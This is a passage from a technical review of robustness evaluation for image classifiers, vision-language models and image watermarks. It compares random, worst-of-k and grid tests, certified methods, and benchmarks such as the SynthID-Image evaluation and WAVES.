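Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended this approach to changes in the camera's viewpoint, which also alter perspective. For a camera that turns sideways, they certified 76% of handwritten digits when the range was 0° to 1°, 25% when it was 0° to 5°, and none when it was 0° to 10°. Some decline is unavoidable, because a wider range contains every failure of a narrower one. But wide ranges also make pixel brightness harder to bound, so the 0% result is poor evidence that the digits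 would be misclassified within 10°. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range.

The same caution applies to their case study, a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. They certified only 1% of its test images under rotations of 1° and interpret this as limited robustness. That may be right, but a low certified share shows only that proofs are missing for the other images. Showing limited robustness would require images that the classifier gets wrong under these rotations.

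### TSS

Li and colleagues certify larger photographs by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. The label then stays the same as long as the image changes by less than

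D = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so D is 0.64.

A proof for a range of angles then takes three steps:

1. The software rotates the image to N evenly spaced angles, checks that the smoothed classifier gives the correct label at each, and keeps the smallest value of D.
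2. It computes a limit M on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of the N samples. To do so, it measures distances at many finer angles and adds an allowance, based on a Lipschitz constant, for the change between them.
3. If M is less than D, every rotated image is within the safe distance of a sample with the correct label, so the label is the same at every angle.

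In the example, the proof would be complete with an M of 0.5 but would need more closely spaced samples with an M of 0.7. Using two sets of angles saves a lot of computation, because the classifier runs only on the N samples, with up to 10,000 noisy copies of each. At the finer angles, the software only compares images. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 samples and divided each gap into 199 steps, for about 110,000 steps in all. Computing M took less than two seconds per image on average.

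Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, and the theory for smoothed classifiers covers that case directly, so blur strengths don't need to be sampled. Rotations don't combine this way, because the software interpolates each time it rotates the image. Two turns of 15° therefore give a different result from one turn of 30°.

On 500 ImageNet photographs rotated within ±30°, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 30.4%. It remained correct on 37.8% under the strongest searches Li and colleagues tried. Its per-image worst-case accuracy therefore lies between these figures. If images it misclassifies when upright count as failures, W is between 62.2% and 69.6%.

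A certified system is not necessarily more robust than an uncertified one. Under similar searches, an ordinary network classified 37.0% of the rotated photographs correctly, almost the same as the smoothed classifier. When the searches enlarged or shrank the photographs by up to 30%, the ordinary network did better, at 49.8% to the smoothed classifier's 36.4%. However, 49.8% is only an upper limit on the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy, because the searches may have missed failures. The smoothed classifier has a certified minimum of 26.4%.

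That minimum could be wrong, because the software estimates p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of noisy copies. Li and colleagues set the chance of error at 0.1%. Their rotation certificates also assume a black border outside the largest circle that fits in the image. Those certificates and DeepG's both assume bilinear interpolation, so a photo editor that interpolates differently can produce a 10° rotation that neither proof covers.

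## How the choice changes results for image classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues tested the same image classifiers with a random-strength test, a worst-of-10 test and a grid search, so their work shows how much results can differ between the three. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits and deeper residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These networks were close to the state of the art when they first posted the work in 2017.

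### One draw, ten draws and 775 settings

All three tests rotated images by up to 30° in either direction and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. The random test drew one combination of angle and shifts per image. Worst-of-10 drew ten and counted the image as correct only if the classifier got all ten right. The grid test applied the same rule to a grid of 775 combinations.

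| Accuracy | Untouched | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

A developer could truthfully report that the MNIST classifier correctly classifies 94% of digits after a random rotation and shift, or that, for 74% of digits, there is at least one combination of rotation and shift at which it misclassifies the digit.

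The choice of test also affects comparisons between networks. Leaving random crops out of ImageNet training lowered accuracy by 4 points on one random draw (from 63.4% to 59.1%) and by 15 points on the grid (from 31.4% to 16.5%). On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to pixel values. The standard network was more accurate on a random draw (60.9% against 58.3%) but less accurate on the grid (2.8% against 6.0%).

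Many of the classifier's errors on MNIST occur only when shifts and rotations are combined. It misreads 10.2% of digits under at least one tested shift and 29.0% under at least one tested rotation. Both figures include the 0.7% that it misreads unaltered, so it misreads at most 38.5% under shifts alone or rotations alone. With the full grid of combinations, it misreads 74.0% under at least one. The classifier therefore reads at least 35% of digits correctly under every separate shift and rotation tested, but misreads them under some combination.

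### Why ten random tries beat a gradient search

The gradient search that Engstrom and colleagues tried missed more than the failures that only a grid could find. It also found fewer failures than ten random draws on all three datasets:

| Accuracy | One random draw | Gradient search, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% |
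| ImageNet | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a 200-step search was no more effective than a single random draw. The search stalled on low peaks in the loss, where the classifier was still correct. It had enough steps to cross the range twice, since each step covered 1% of it.

Random draws don't use the gradient, so they can't get stuck at a local peak. If a fifth of the strengths cause the classifier to mislabel an image, ten draws will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A gradient search could also start from ten random points, but ten searches of 200 steps would take more runs of the network than the full grid search. High accuracy after a gradient search is therefore weak evidence of robustness to rotation. On CIFAR-10, a gradient search would have given a worst-case accuracy of 62.7%, but the grid search showed that it was at most 2.8%.

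### Cropping and the fill colour

The results of the black-canvas check, for which Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on padded images, show how much the lost edges matter.

| Accuracy | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edges cut off | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 70.2% | 25.5% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet, edges cut off | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
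| ImageNet, black canvas | 46.6% | 29.5% | 15.4% |

Keeping the whole image in view helped a little on CIFAR-10, so lost content may cause some of the failures there. It can't be the only cause, because more than 93% of the images still failed somewhere on the grid. On ImageNet, the padded networks did worse throughout. They were different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping, but it also doesn't support the idea that cropping explains the failures.

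The fill used for the empty corners of a transformed image also affects accuracy, mainly in the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted images with black corners, then tested it on images whose corners mirrored the picture. Accuracy on a random draw fell from 91.1% to 87.7%, while worst-case accuracy over the grid fell from 59.9% to 40.6%. Testing only random draws could therefore make the fill seem unimportant.

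### How failures are spread over the images

The drop from one draw to ten depends on how the failures are spread. Let q(x) be the share of strengths in the range that break image x. With uniform draws, this equals r(x), the chance of failure on one draw, so the worst-of-k formula becomes

Wₖ = 1 − E[(1 − q(x))ᵏ],

where E is the average over all images. The same formula appears in work on language models that get several attempts at a problem. There, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show, it gives the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

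Suppose the accuracy on one random draw is m. If every image had the same chance of passing a draw, that chance would be m, and worst-of-k accuracy would be mᵏ. If each image either always passed or always failed, worst-of-k accuracy would stay at m. All other cases lie between these two. Worst-of-k accuracy is the average of the images' pass probabilities, each raised to the k-th power. It can't fall below mᵏ because the average of k-th powers is never below the k-th power of the average (Jensen's inequality), and it can't exceed m because raising a number between 0 and 1 to the k-th power never increases it.

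| Worst-of-10 accuracy | If q were equal for all images | Measured | If images always passed or always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.2% | 73.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 20.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.0% | 47.8% | 63.4% |

On all three datasets, the measured figures rule out equal q, so some images must be much more fragile than others. ImageNet comes closest to the all-or-nothing case, probably in part because the network gets 24% of the photographs wrong before any transformation, and many of those are likely to stay wrong at most strengths. Engstrom and colleagues also counted the grid settings at which each image failed. Most images failed at only a few, but about 10% of the MNIST digits that the network classified correctly when untransformed failed at a fifth or more of the settings.

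### Predicting the grid from eleven draws

The accuracies for one draw and for ten are enough to fit a simple model of q. The Beta distribution describes values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and can pile them up near 0, near 1 or at both ends. If q follows it, the expected accuracy after k draws is

[b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)].

The first factor is the accuracy on one random draw. Each later factor is the chance that an image passes the next draw, given that it passed all the earlier ones. The factors rise towards 1 because robust images make up a growing share of those that remain.

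Engstrom and colleagues did not fit such a model, but their published figures are enough to fit one. Solving for a and b gives a predicted accuracy for 775 random draws, which the table compares with the measured grid accuracy. The table includes the networks they trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Network | a | b | Predicted, 775 draws | Measured, grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
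| MNIST, standard | 0.22 | 3.58 | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.11 | 0.19 | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| MNIST, random training | 0.005 | 0.76 | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random training | 0.06 | 0.60 | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, random training | 0.13 | 0.28 | 29.2% | 32.9% |

Two parameters can always fit two figures exactly, so only the grid results test the model. All six predictions are within about four points of the measured grid accuracy, although the one for the standard CIFAR-10 network is only half the measured value. Given how unevenly the failures are spread, much of the large gap between random and grid accuracy therefore comes from having 775 chances to fail instead of one.

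The match should not be exact, because grid points are evenly spaced, while random draws leave gaps and clusters. If the strengths at which the classifier fails on an image fill exactly 1/775 of the range, 775 random draws miss them all with probability (1 − 1/775)⁷⁷⁵, or 37%. A 775-point grid always hits at least one if they form a block the shape of one grid cell. The grid also gives more weight to the largest shifts. Of its 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift, 16 lie on the outer edge of the range, where a uniform draw almost never falls. Both differences could push the measured accuracy below the prediction.

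If some images are completely robust, the Beta model errs in the other direction, because it gives every image a q above zero and so predicts that each one eventually fails with enough draws. Ten draws also provide little information about images with q well below 10%, and results after hundreds of draws depend on those images. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with problems that a model solves too rarely to measure in a limited number of attempts.

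For large k, the share of images that survive k draws falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this kind of slow decline for any distribution with a similar shape near zero. With the fitted values of a, doubling the number of draws removes about 35% of the remaining images for the standard CIFAR-10 network, but only 7.5% for the ImageNet network. If a few extra draws remove almost no images, that is therefore poor evidence that the search is nearly complete. On ImageNet, going from 10 random draws to the grid lowered accuracy by a further 16 percentage points.

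The result also depends heavily on the network. Barbany Mayor repeated the MNIST experiment with a different small network and the same rotations and shifts. This network classified 99.1% of unmodified digits correctly, almost the same share as Engstrom and colleagues' network, but its accuracy was 27.2% for worst-of-10 and 0.0% on the grid.

### Training on random draws and on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways to train a classifier to handle rotations and shifts. In random training, the network learns from one randomly transformed copy of each image at every step. In worst-of-10 training, the software makes ten such copies, runs the network on all of them and trains it on the one with the highest loss.

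| Accuracy | Untouched | One random draw | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random training | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 training | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random training | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
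| ImageNet, random training | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 training | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, random training solves most of the problem, whether measured on a random draw or on the grid. On CIFAR-10, random and worst-of-10 training differ by less than 2 points on a random draw but by 10 on the grid, so a random-strength test would hide most of the benefit of worst-of-10 training.

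On ImageNet, random training raised accuracy on a random draw by 5 points but grid accuracy by only 1.5. The grid gain was small partly because accuracy on untouched photographs fell by 10 points, and the grid includes the untouched image, so a photograph misclassified there can't pass. Of the photographs each network classified correctly when untouched, the standard network passed the whole grid on 41%, the randomly trained network on 50% and the worst-of-10 network on 69%. Random training therefore made the network more robust on photographs it recognised, but less so than worst-of-10 training, which caused no such drop in accuracy on untouched photographs.

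Rare failures come up more often in worst-of-10 training than in random training. If 2% of strengths break an image, random training uses one of them in 2% of the steps that use this image. Ten random draws include at least one failing strength 18% of the time, and the software will usually pick it because failures tend to have the highest loss. Each worst-of-10 step needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, which made training about six times slower.

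In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographed house numbers, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows when the network's output for a transformed image differs from its output for the original. With this penalty, training on random transformations gave about the same worst-case accuracy as ordinary training on deliberately chosen bad ones, with a fraction of the computation. Random training may be weak mainly because of what the network learns from each transformation, and less because the transformations are random.

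Yang and colleagues also found that their penalised networks beat several designs built to handle rotations and shifts. They point out that researchers had mostly tested such designs on random transformations, where poor performance at particular strengths is easy to miss.

A classifier can also use random draws when it makes a prediction. Engstrom and colleagues had networks classify several copies of each image, randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and return the most frequent label. If only a few scattered strengths cause errors on an image, most copies get the correct label, which then wins the vote. Voting raised the standard ImageNet network's grid accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%. On MNIST it lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on untouched images by 12 points. It worked better after worst-of-10 training, reaching 56% on ImageNet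 and 82% on CIFAR-10.

Worst-of-k accuracy can't be interpreted without k, because even after worst-of-10 training, networks can score well on a worst-of-10 test and much lower under a more thorough search. Barbany Mayor trained networks this way on digits that he also sheared by up to 20° and scaled by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. They scored 75.9% when he tried ten random combinations per digit and 39.6% when he tried 100.

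### Vision-language models

Many newer studies test vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Most report averages, but two also report the share of images affected at least once. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, rotated images by −30° and +30° and shifted them sideways by up to 16 pixels. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on newer open models. Both groups compared the model's answers to the altered images with its answer to the unaltered one. The last row of the table comes from Wani and colleagues, and the others come from Rosenfeld and colleagues. The two groups used different sets of questions.

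| Share of answers that changed | Two rotations: average | Two rotations: at least once | Eight shifts: average | Eight shifts: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 15% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16% | 27% | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14% | 30% | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 17% | 6% | 17% |

For Qwen3-VL-2B, a single rotation changes the answer about twice as often as a single shift, but the share of images whose answer changes at least once is the same for both. The test applied eight shifts but only two rotations to each image, so the "at least once" columns don't show which transformation is harder.

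With only two rotations, the figures also reveal how much the failures overlap. Twice the average minus the share affected at least once is the share of images whose answer changed both times. For Qwen3-VL-2B this is 2 × 12.2 − 16.6, or 7.8%. For GPT-4o it is only about 1%, so tilting left and tilting right changed the answers on almost entirely different images. (The published GPT-4o figures are rounded, which leaves an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, and they come from just 560 images.)

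The test used only two angles, so the at-least-once figures may be far below the share of images whose answer would change at some angle between −30° and 30°. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old as of late 2026, so their rates may not hold for current models.

The gap widens with more alterations. Across 24 altered versions of each image, including crops, rescaled copies and overlaid text, Wani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B changed 7.9% of its answers, but changed at least one answer on 37.6% of images. If every image's answer were equally likely to change each time, the second figure would be about 86%, so here too the changes cluster in fragile images. The overlaid text included instructions such as "Answer is X", so the 37.6% overstates the effect of everyday transformations alone. Larger models were no more stable by this measure, with at least one changed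 answer on 47.1% of images for Gemma-3-4B and 67.1% for Gemma-3-12B.

A changed answer can be correct. In a sample of 6,986 rotated copies, Wani and colleagues counted 390 answers that went from right to wrong and 262 that went from wrong to right. About 12% of answers changed, but accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, should get a different answer after a rotation. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated these from questions that don't depend on orientation, and rotated the images in steps of 30° around the full circle. Answers to the questions that don't depend on orientation changed less often, but a considerable number still changed.

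*GeoBench* (2025), a benchmark of geometry problems, reports that random rotations within ±20° left the scores of Qwen models almost unchanged. These average scores don't show whether the models gave the same answers as before or whether gains and losses cancelled out.

Other recent papers test fixed angles and report either an average or a separate result for each angle. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether multimodal models recognise a rotated character as the same character, and pools the results over angles from 10° to 90°. The models rarely mistook different characters for the same one, but often failed to match a character to its rotated version. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can name an image's rotation, so it measures how well they perceive orientation rather than how well they ignore it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 99% of upright images, 51% at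 90°, 5% at 180° and 9% at 270°. An average over the four angles would have hidden these differences.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures the per-image worst case for classifiers, though for shifts rather than rotations. It tests 169 shifts of up to 6 whole pixels in each direction and counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets all of them right. Standard vision transformers lost 25% of their accuracy in the smaller version and 14% in the larger. A redesigned network that avoids sampling errors lost 2% in the smaller version and less than 1% in the larger. The paper repeats the test with half-pixel steps because one competing design guarantees the same output only for whole-pixel shifts, and would look perfectly robust to translation if those were the only shifts tested.

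## How the choice changes results for image watermarks

Gowal and colleagues tested eight watermarks at both random and extreme transformation strengths, using the same images and detection thresholds. Their results therefore show how much the choice of strength changes a watermark's score and whether it changes which watermark scores best.

### The SynthID-Image evaluation

SynthID-Image consists of two neural networks. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished image. The decoder returns a detection score and, separately, the bits of a message. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

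E[loss(dec(τ(enc(x))), marked) + loss(dec(τ(x)), unmarked)],

where enc is the encoder, dec is the decoder, and E is the average over images x and randomly drawn transformations τ. A limit on the visible difference between enc(x) and x keeps the mark faint. The training therefore aims at a good average over random transformations, which is also what a random-strength test measures.

The evaluation compares seven published watermarks with SynthID-O, a variant of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partner companies. SynthID-O hides a 136-bit message in a 512 × 512 pixel image. The evaluation uses 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 30 transformations in six groups: colour, noise, overlay, quality, spatial and combination.

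In the "random" setting, the software draws each strength uniformly from a range. The "worst" setting tests an extreme strength but doesn't search for the strength that most damages each image, so the TPR at those strengths could be lower than the published figure.

| TPR at 0.1% FPR | Random strengths | Extreme strengths | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 0.3 |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 7 |
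| VideoSeal-1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 12 |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 68.8% | 10 |
| VideoSeal-0.0 | 78.6% | 61.6% | 17 |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 6 |
| InvisMark | 70.2% | 60.3% | 10 |
| TrustMark-P | 66.5% | 54.4% | 12 |

(Some of these figures are midpoints. When the detection score is a count of matching bits, many images tie, and no threshold gives an FPR of exactly 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues then report a narrow range.)

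SynthID-O leads WAM by 9.4 points at random strengths and by 16.4 points at extreme ones. However, SynthID-O's share of missed watermarks grows more in relative terms. It rises about fourteenfold, from 0.02% to 0.28%, while WAM's less than doubles, from 9.4% to 16.6%.

The scores for the six groups reproduce the overall scores if the test includes eight spatial transformations, seven colour changes, two overlays, and four each of noise, quality and combined transformations, with the untouched image as the thirtieth case. If these counts are right, SynthID-O missed about 820 of 290,000 images in the extreme-strength test, and about 95% of those misses came from the four combined transformations.

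The evaluation doesn't report the share of images that escape detection under at least one of the 29 extreme settings, but the same counts put it between about 2% and 8%. SynthID-O missed an average of 1.9% of marks under the four extreme combinations, so it must have missed at least 1.9% under one of them. If no image failed under more than one setting, the misses would be spread over 8.2% of the images. Even the lower limit is well above the 0.28% that a reader might take from the table, and intermediate strengths could raise the share further.

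### Which transformations cause the losses

The overall loss comes from different groups of transformations in different watermarks.

| TPR, random → extreme | WAM | StegaStamp | VideoSeal-0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 96.1% → 56.0% | 49.7% → 27.5% | 78.7% → 28.4% |
| Spatial | 84.3% → 76.0% | 25.5% → 15.6% | 56.2% → 39.1% |
| Colour | 81.3% → 84.0% | 100% → 99.8% | 76.1% → 66.3% |
| Quality | 100% → 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 98.7% → 82.4% |
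| Noise | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 97.2% → 91.4% |
| Overlay | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.8% |

WAM misses 3.9% of marks under combinations at random strengths and 44% at extreme strengths. Combinations are only four of the 29 transformations, but this 40-point loss accounts for about 5.5 of the 7 points that WAM loses overall. The random-strength test barely reveals this weakness because random draws rarely make every part of a combination severe at once. If more than 9% of the draws were as damaging as the extreme setting, they alone would raise the average miss rate above 3.9%, so at least nine in ten must have been milder.

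VideoSeal-0.0 scores six points higher than StegaStamp at random strengths but five points lower at extreme ones. StegaStamp's result depends mostly on the kind of transformation. It detects nearly every mark after noise or colour changes, however strong, but only a quarter after spatial changes at random strengths, so its score can't fall much further when those changes become severe. VideoSeal-0.0 does moderately well on every kind of transformation at random strengths, but its score drops in almost every group at extreme ones.

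In both tests, VideoSeal-0.0 does better on images that people often rotate or crop, while StegaStamp does better on images that mainly go through compression and colour filters. The overall ranking depends on the strength only because it combines these cases. Someone choosing between the two would need to know which transformations their images will undergo, as well as how strong these will be.

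Whether the ranking of the two watermarks changes also depends on the measure. StegaStamp has the higher average bit accuracy in both tests, with 85.0% against 82.7% at random strengths and 82.6% against 76.0% at extreme ones.

Image size can change the ranking too. In a separate run, Gowal and colleagues resized the photographs to each watermark's preferred size before transforming them. StegaStamp then beat VideoSeal-0.0 in both tests, but second place now depended on strength. VideoSeal-1.0 led WAM by 4.4 points at random strengths (86.7% to 82.3%) and trailed it by only 0.6 points at extreme ones (78.8% to 79.4%).

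### Why WAM does better on extreme colours

WAM's score on colour changes rises from 81.3% at random strengths to 84.0% at the supposedly worst ones, possibly because many colour settings are severe at both ends of their range. If the test used the bright end of a brightness range and WAM has more trouble with dark images, random draws would include harder cases that the "worst" setting leaves out.

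The other measurements in the evaluation count against this explanation. WAM's message is decoded less accurately after colour changes at the extreme settings, with average bit accuracy falling from 88.4% to 84.3%. When Gowal and colleagues detected WAM by its message, the TPR for colour changes also fell, from about 77% to 70%.

The reversal appears only with WAM's usual detection score. WAM marks the parts of an image that it classifies as watermarked, and the score is their total area. Perhaps extreme colours make WAM mark a larger area whether or not an image has a watermark, which would raise both the TPR and the number of false alarms. Publishing the FPR for colour changes alone would show whether this happened. Gowal and colleagues do not comment on the reversal, so both explanations are guesses, though the second fits the figures better.

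### One threshold or many

A tester can make a watermark look more robust by choosing a new threshold for every transformation. Suppose the detection scores of unmarked images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 then gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that blurring halves the standard deviation to 0.5, and that blurred marked images score 2.5 on average with the same standard deviation.

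| | Threshold | TPR on blurred images | FPR on untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 3.09 | 12% | 0.1% |
| New threshold for blurred images | 1.55 | 97% | 6% |

The new, lower threshold gives an FPR of 0.1% on blurred images, so a paper could correctly report a TPR of 97% at that FPR. But people running a deployed detector don't know in advance which images have been blurred. If they used this threshold for every image, the detector would raise a false alarm on 6% of ordinary photographs.

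Gowal and colleagues give each watermark a single threshold, set so that the false positive rate averages 0.1% over all the extreme transformations. They use the same threshold for the random strengths, so the difference between their extreme and random results comes from the strengths, not the threshold.

An average FPR can still hide differences between transformations. If one of 29 transformations caused all the false alarms, its own FPR could be 2.9% while the average stayed at 0.1%. The calibration also doesn't set the FPR on untouched images, which a deployed detector would process all the time. An FPR of 0.1% is also high for a large service, and a stricter threshold would lower the TPR of any watermark with many scores just above the current threshold.

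For deployment, Gowal and colleagues describe a method that needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. They keep a calibration set of n unmarked images and compute for each new image

p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector reports a mark if p is no greater than the chosen FPR. With 9,999 calibration images and an FPR of 0.1%, it reports a mark if at most nine of them score at least as high as the new image. The guarantee holds if new unmarked images resemble the calibration set. Developers can add transformed copies to that set to prepare for altered images. Using several copies of the same photograph doubles the guaranteed limit, to 0.2% in this example, although Gowal and colleagues say they have never seen the real rate rise this way.

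In *WARP*, Abud and colleagues instead calculate the threshold with the coin-flip model, which also gives one threshold for all transformations. They checked the model on TrustMark with 100,000 unmarked photographs and 5,000 marked ones with increasing amounts of added noise. A statistical test showed that the bits were not perfect coin flips, but at FPRs of 1% and below, the calculated threshold gave nearly the same TPR as one set by counting false alarms. This is good evidence that the model works for TrustMark under noise, but other watermarks, or transformations that push the bits of unmarked images in one direction, would need separate checks.

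### How far to trust the comparison

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Image, chose the transformations and ran the test. Gowal and colleagues count listing and tuning transformations among the key parts of their development work, so their watermark was probably trained on many of the transformations in the test. Other developers built the competing watermarks using different lists of transformations. StegaStamp's low score on spatial changes, for example, may reflect its training as much as its method.

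Scores also depend on the strength ranges, which Gowal and colleagues tuned by hand, guided by human raters. They show an example picture for each transformation, but their account of the test gives no numbers for the ranges. A reader can't tell whether the rotations stop at 10° or at 45°, and another laboratory could not reproduce the random scores from that account. Wider ranges would lower most scores, but the results don't show by how much.

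The result applies to SynthID-O, the external variant, but may not apply to the version that marks images in Google's own products. The two share a design, but Gowal and colleagues publish robustness figures only for SynthID-O.

Image size doesn't explain SynthID-O's lead. The main test resized every photograph to 512 × 512 pixels, the size SynthID-O was built for, while most competitors work at 256 × 256. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the test on photographs at their original sizes, the lead grew slightly, to 10.6 points at random strengths and 17.2 at extreme ones.

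A fair comparison also has to consider how visible each mark is, because a stronger pattern survives more. The evaluation runs every competitor at its default settings and measures visibility separately. For each watermark, raters looked for flaws in generated images and gave 5,000 ratings to marked images and 5,000 to unmarked ones. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, so its lead doesn't seem to come from a more visible mark. StegaStamp added the most, which may partly explain its perfect scores on noise and quality. To compare watermarks at equal visibility, testers would have to adjust each mark's strength until raters noticed them all equally often, and then repeat the robustness test.

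WAM's message is 32 bits long and SynthID-O's is 136. Shorter messages are usually easier to protect, which makes SynthID-O's lead over WAM more impressive. The choice of detection score also changes WAM's TPR more than the choice between random and extreme strengths does. At extreme strengths, its TPR is 83.4% with its usual score and about 70% when the detector counts message bits.

A test would be more convincing if it came from someone who had no watermark of their own in the comparison. Gowal and colleagues note that Meta maintains a benchmark called Omni Seal Bench, but Meta released VideoSeal and WAM, so it too would be testing its own watermarks. The two benchmarks below come from university and institute researchers, and neither includes SynthID-O.

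### WAVES: strengths plotted against image quality

An, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *WAVES*, a benchmark that applies each everyday distortion at five evenly spaced strengths. They tested Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp on three image collections and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The averages over the five strengths are close to the results of a test that chooses randomly among the same strengths.

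| Average TPR over five strengths | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 9° to 45° | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Crop and resize, 10% to 50% | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| Erased patch, 5% to 25% of the area | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Brightness, 20% to 100% higher | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Contrast, 20% to 100% higher | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Blur, 4 to 20 pixels wide | 56.3% | 0% | 41.4% |
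| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 to 0.1 | 98.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Mean of the eight | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.8% |

The means in the last row, calculated from the published figures, differ by less than two points, although the three watermarks have very different weaknesses. Stable Signature survives crops almost perfectly but fails on every blurred image, while Tree-Ring fails on two thirds of cropped images. Without blur, the means would be 89% for Stable Signature, 84% for StegaStamp and 80% for Tree-Ring.

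The published figures also show how much an average over strengths can hide. An and colleagues report whether the TPR fell to 95% and to 70% at any tested strength. Tree-Ring averages 92.9% under JPEG compression and did fall to 70% or below. But no score can exceed 100%, so if five scores average 92.9%, the lowest must be at least

5 × 92.9% − 4 × 100% = 64.5%.

At the worst single strength, Tree-Ring's TPR was therefore between 64.5% and 70%. The same reasoning gives limits for two other cases.

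| | Average over five strengths | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, noise | 98.0% | 90% to 95% |
| Tree-Ring, JPEG compression | 92.9% | 64.5% to 70% |
| Stable Signature, noise | 87.0% | 35% to 70% |

A watermarking method could score 93% for JPEG compression and still lose almost a third of its marks at one strength. For Stable Signature under noise, the score at the worst single strength is at least 17 points below the average.

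Degrees of rotation and pixels of blur have no common unit, so *WAVES* plots the TPR against the loss of image quality. An and colleagues rescale each of eight automatic quality measures across all the altered images in the benchmark, so that 0.1 marks off the least degraded tenth and 0.9 marks off the most degraded tenth. They then average the rescaled measures to get one number for the damage to an image. The plot shows how much quality an image loses before the detector starts to miss marks.

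| Quality loss at which StegaStamp's TPR falls to 95% | |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.42 |
| Crop and resize | 0.60 |
| Blur | 0.85 |

By this measure, StegaStamp begins to fail under rotation at about half the quality loss at which it begins to fail under blur. A rotation that makes the watermark fail still leaves a usable picture, but a blur strong enough to do so leaves a poor one. Rotation is therefore a more serious weakness for a claim about everyday editing than the similar averages for rotation and blur (36% and 41%) suggest.

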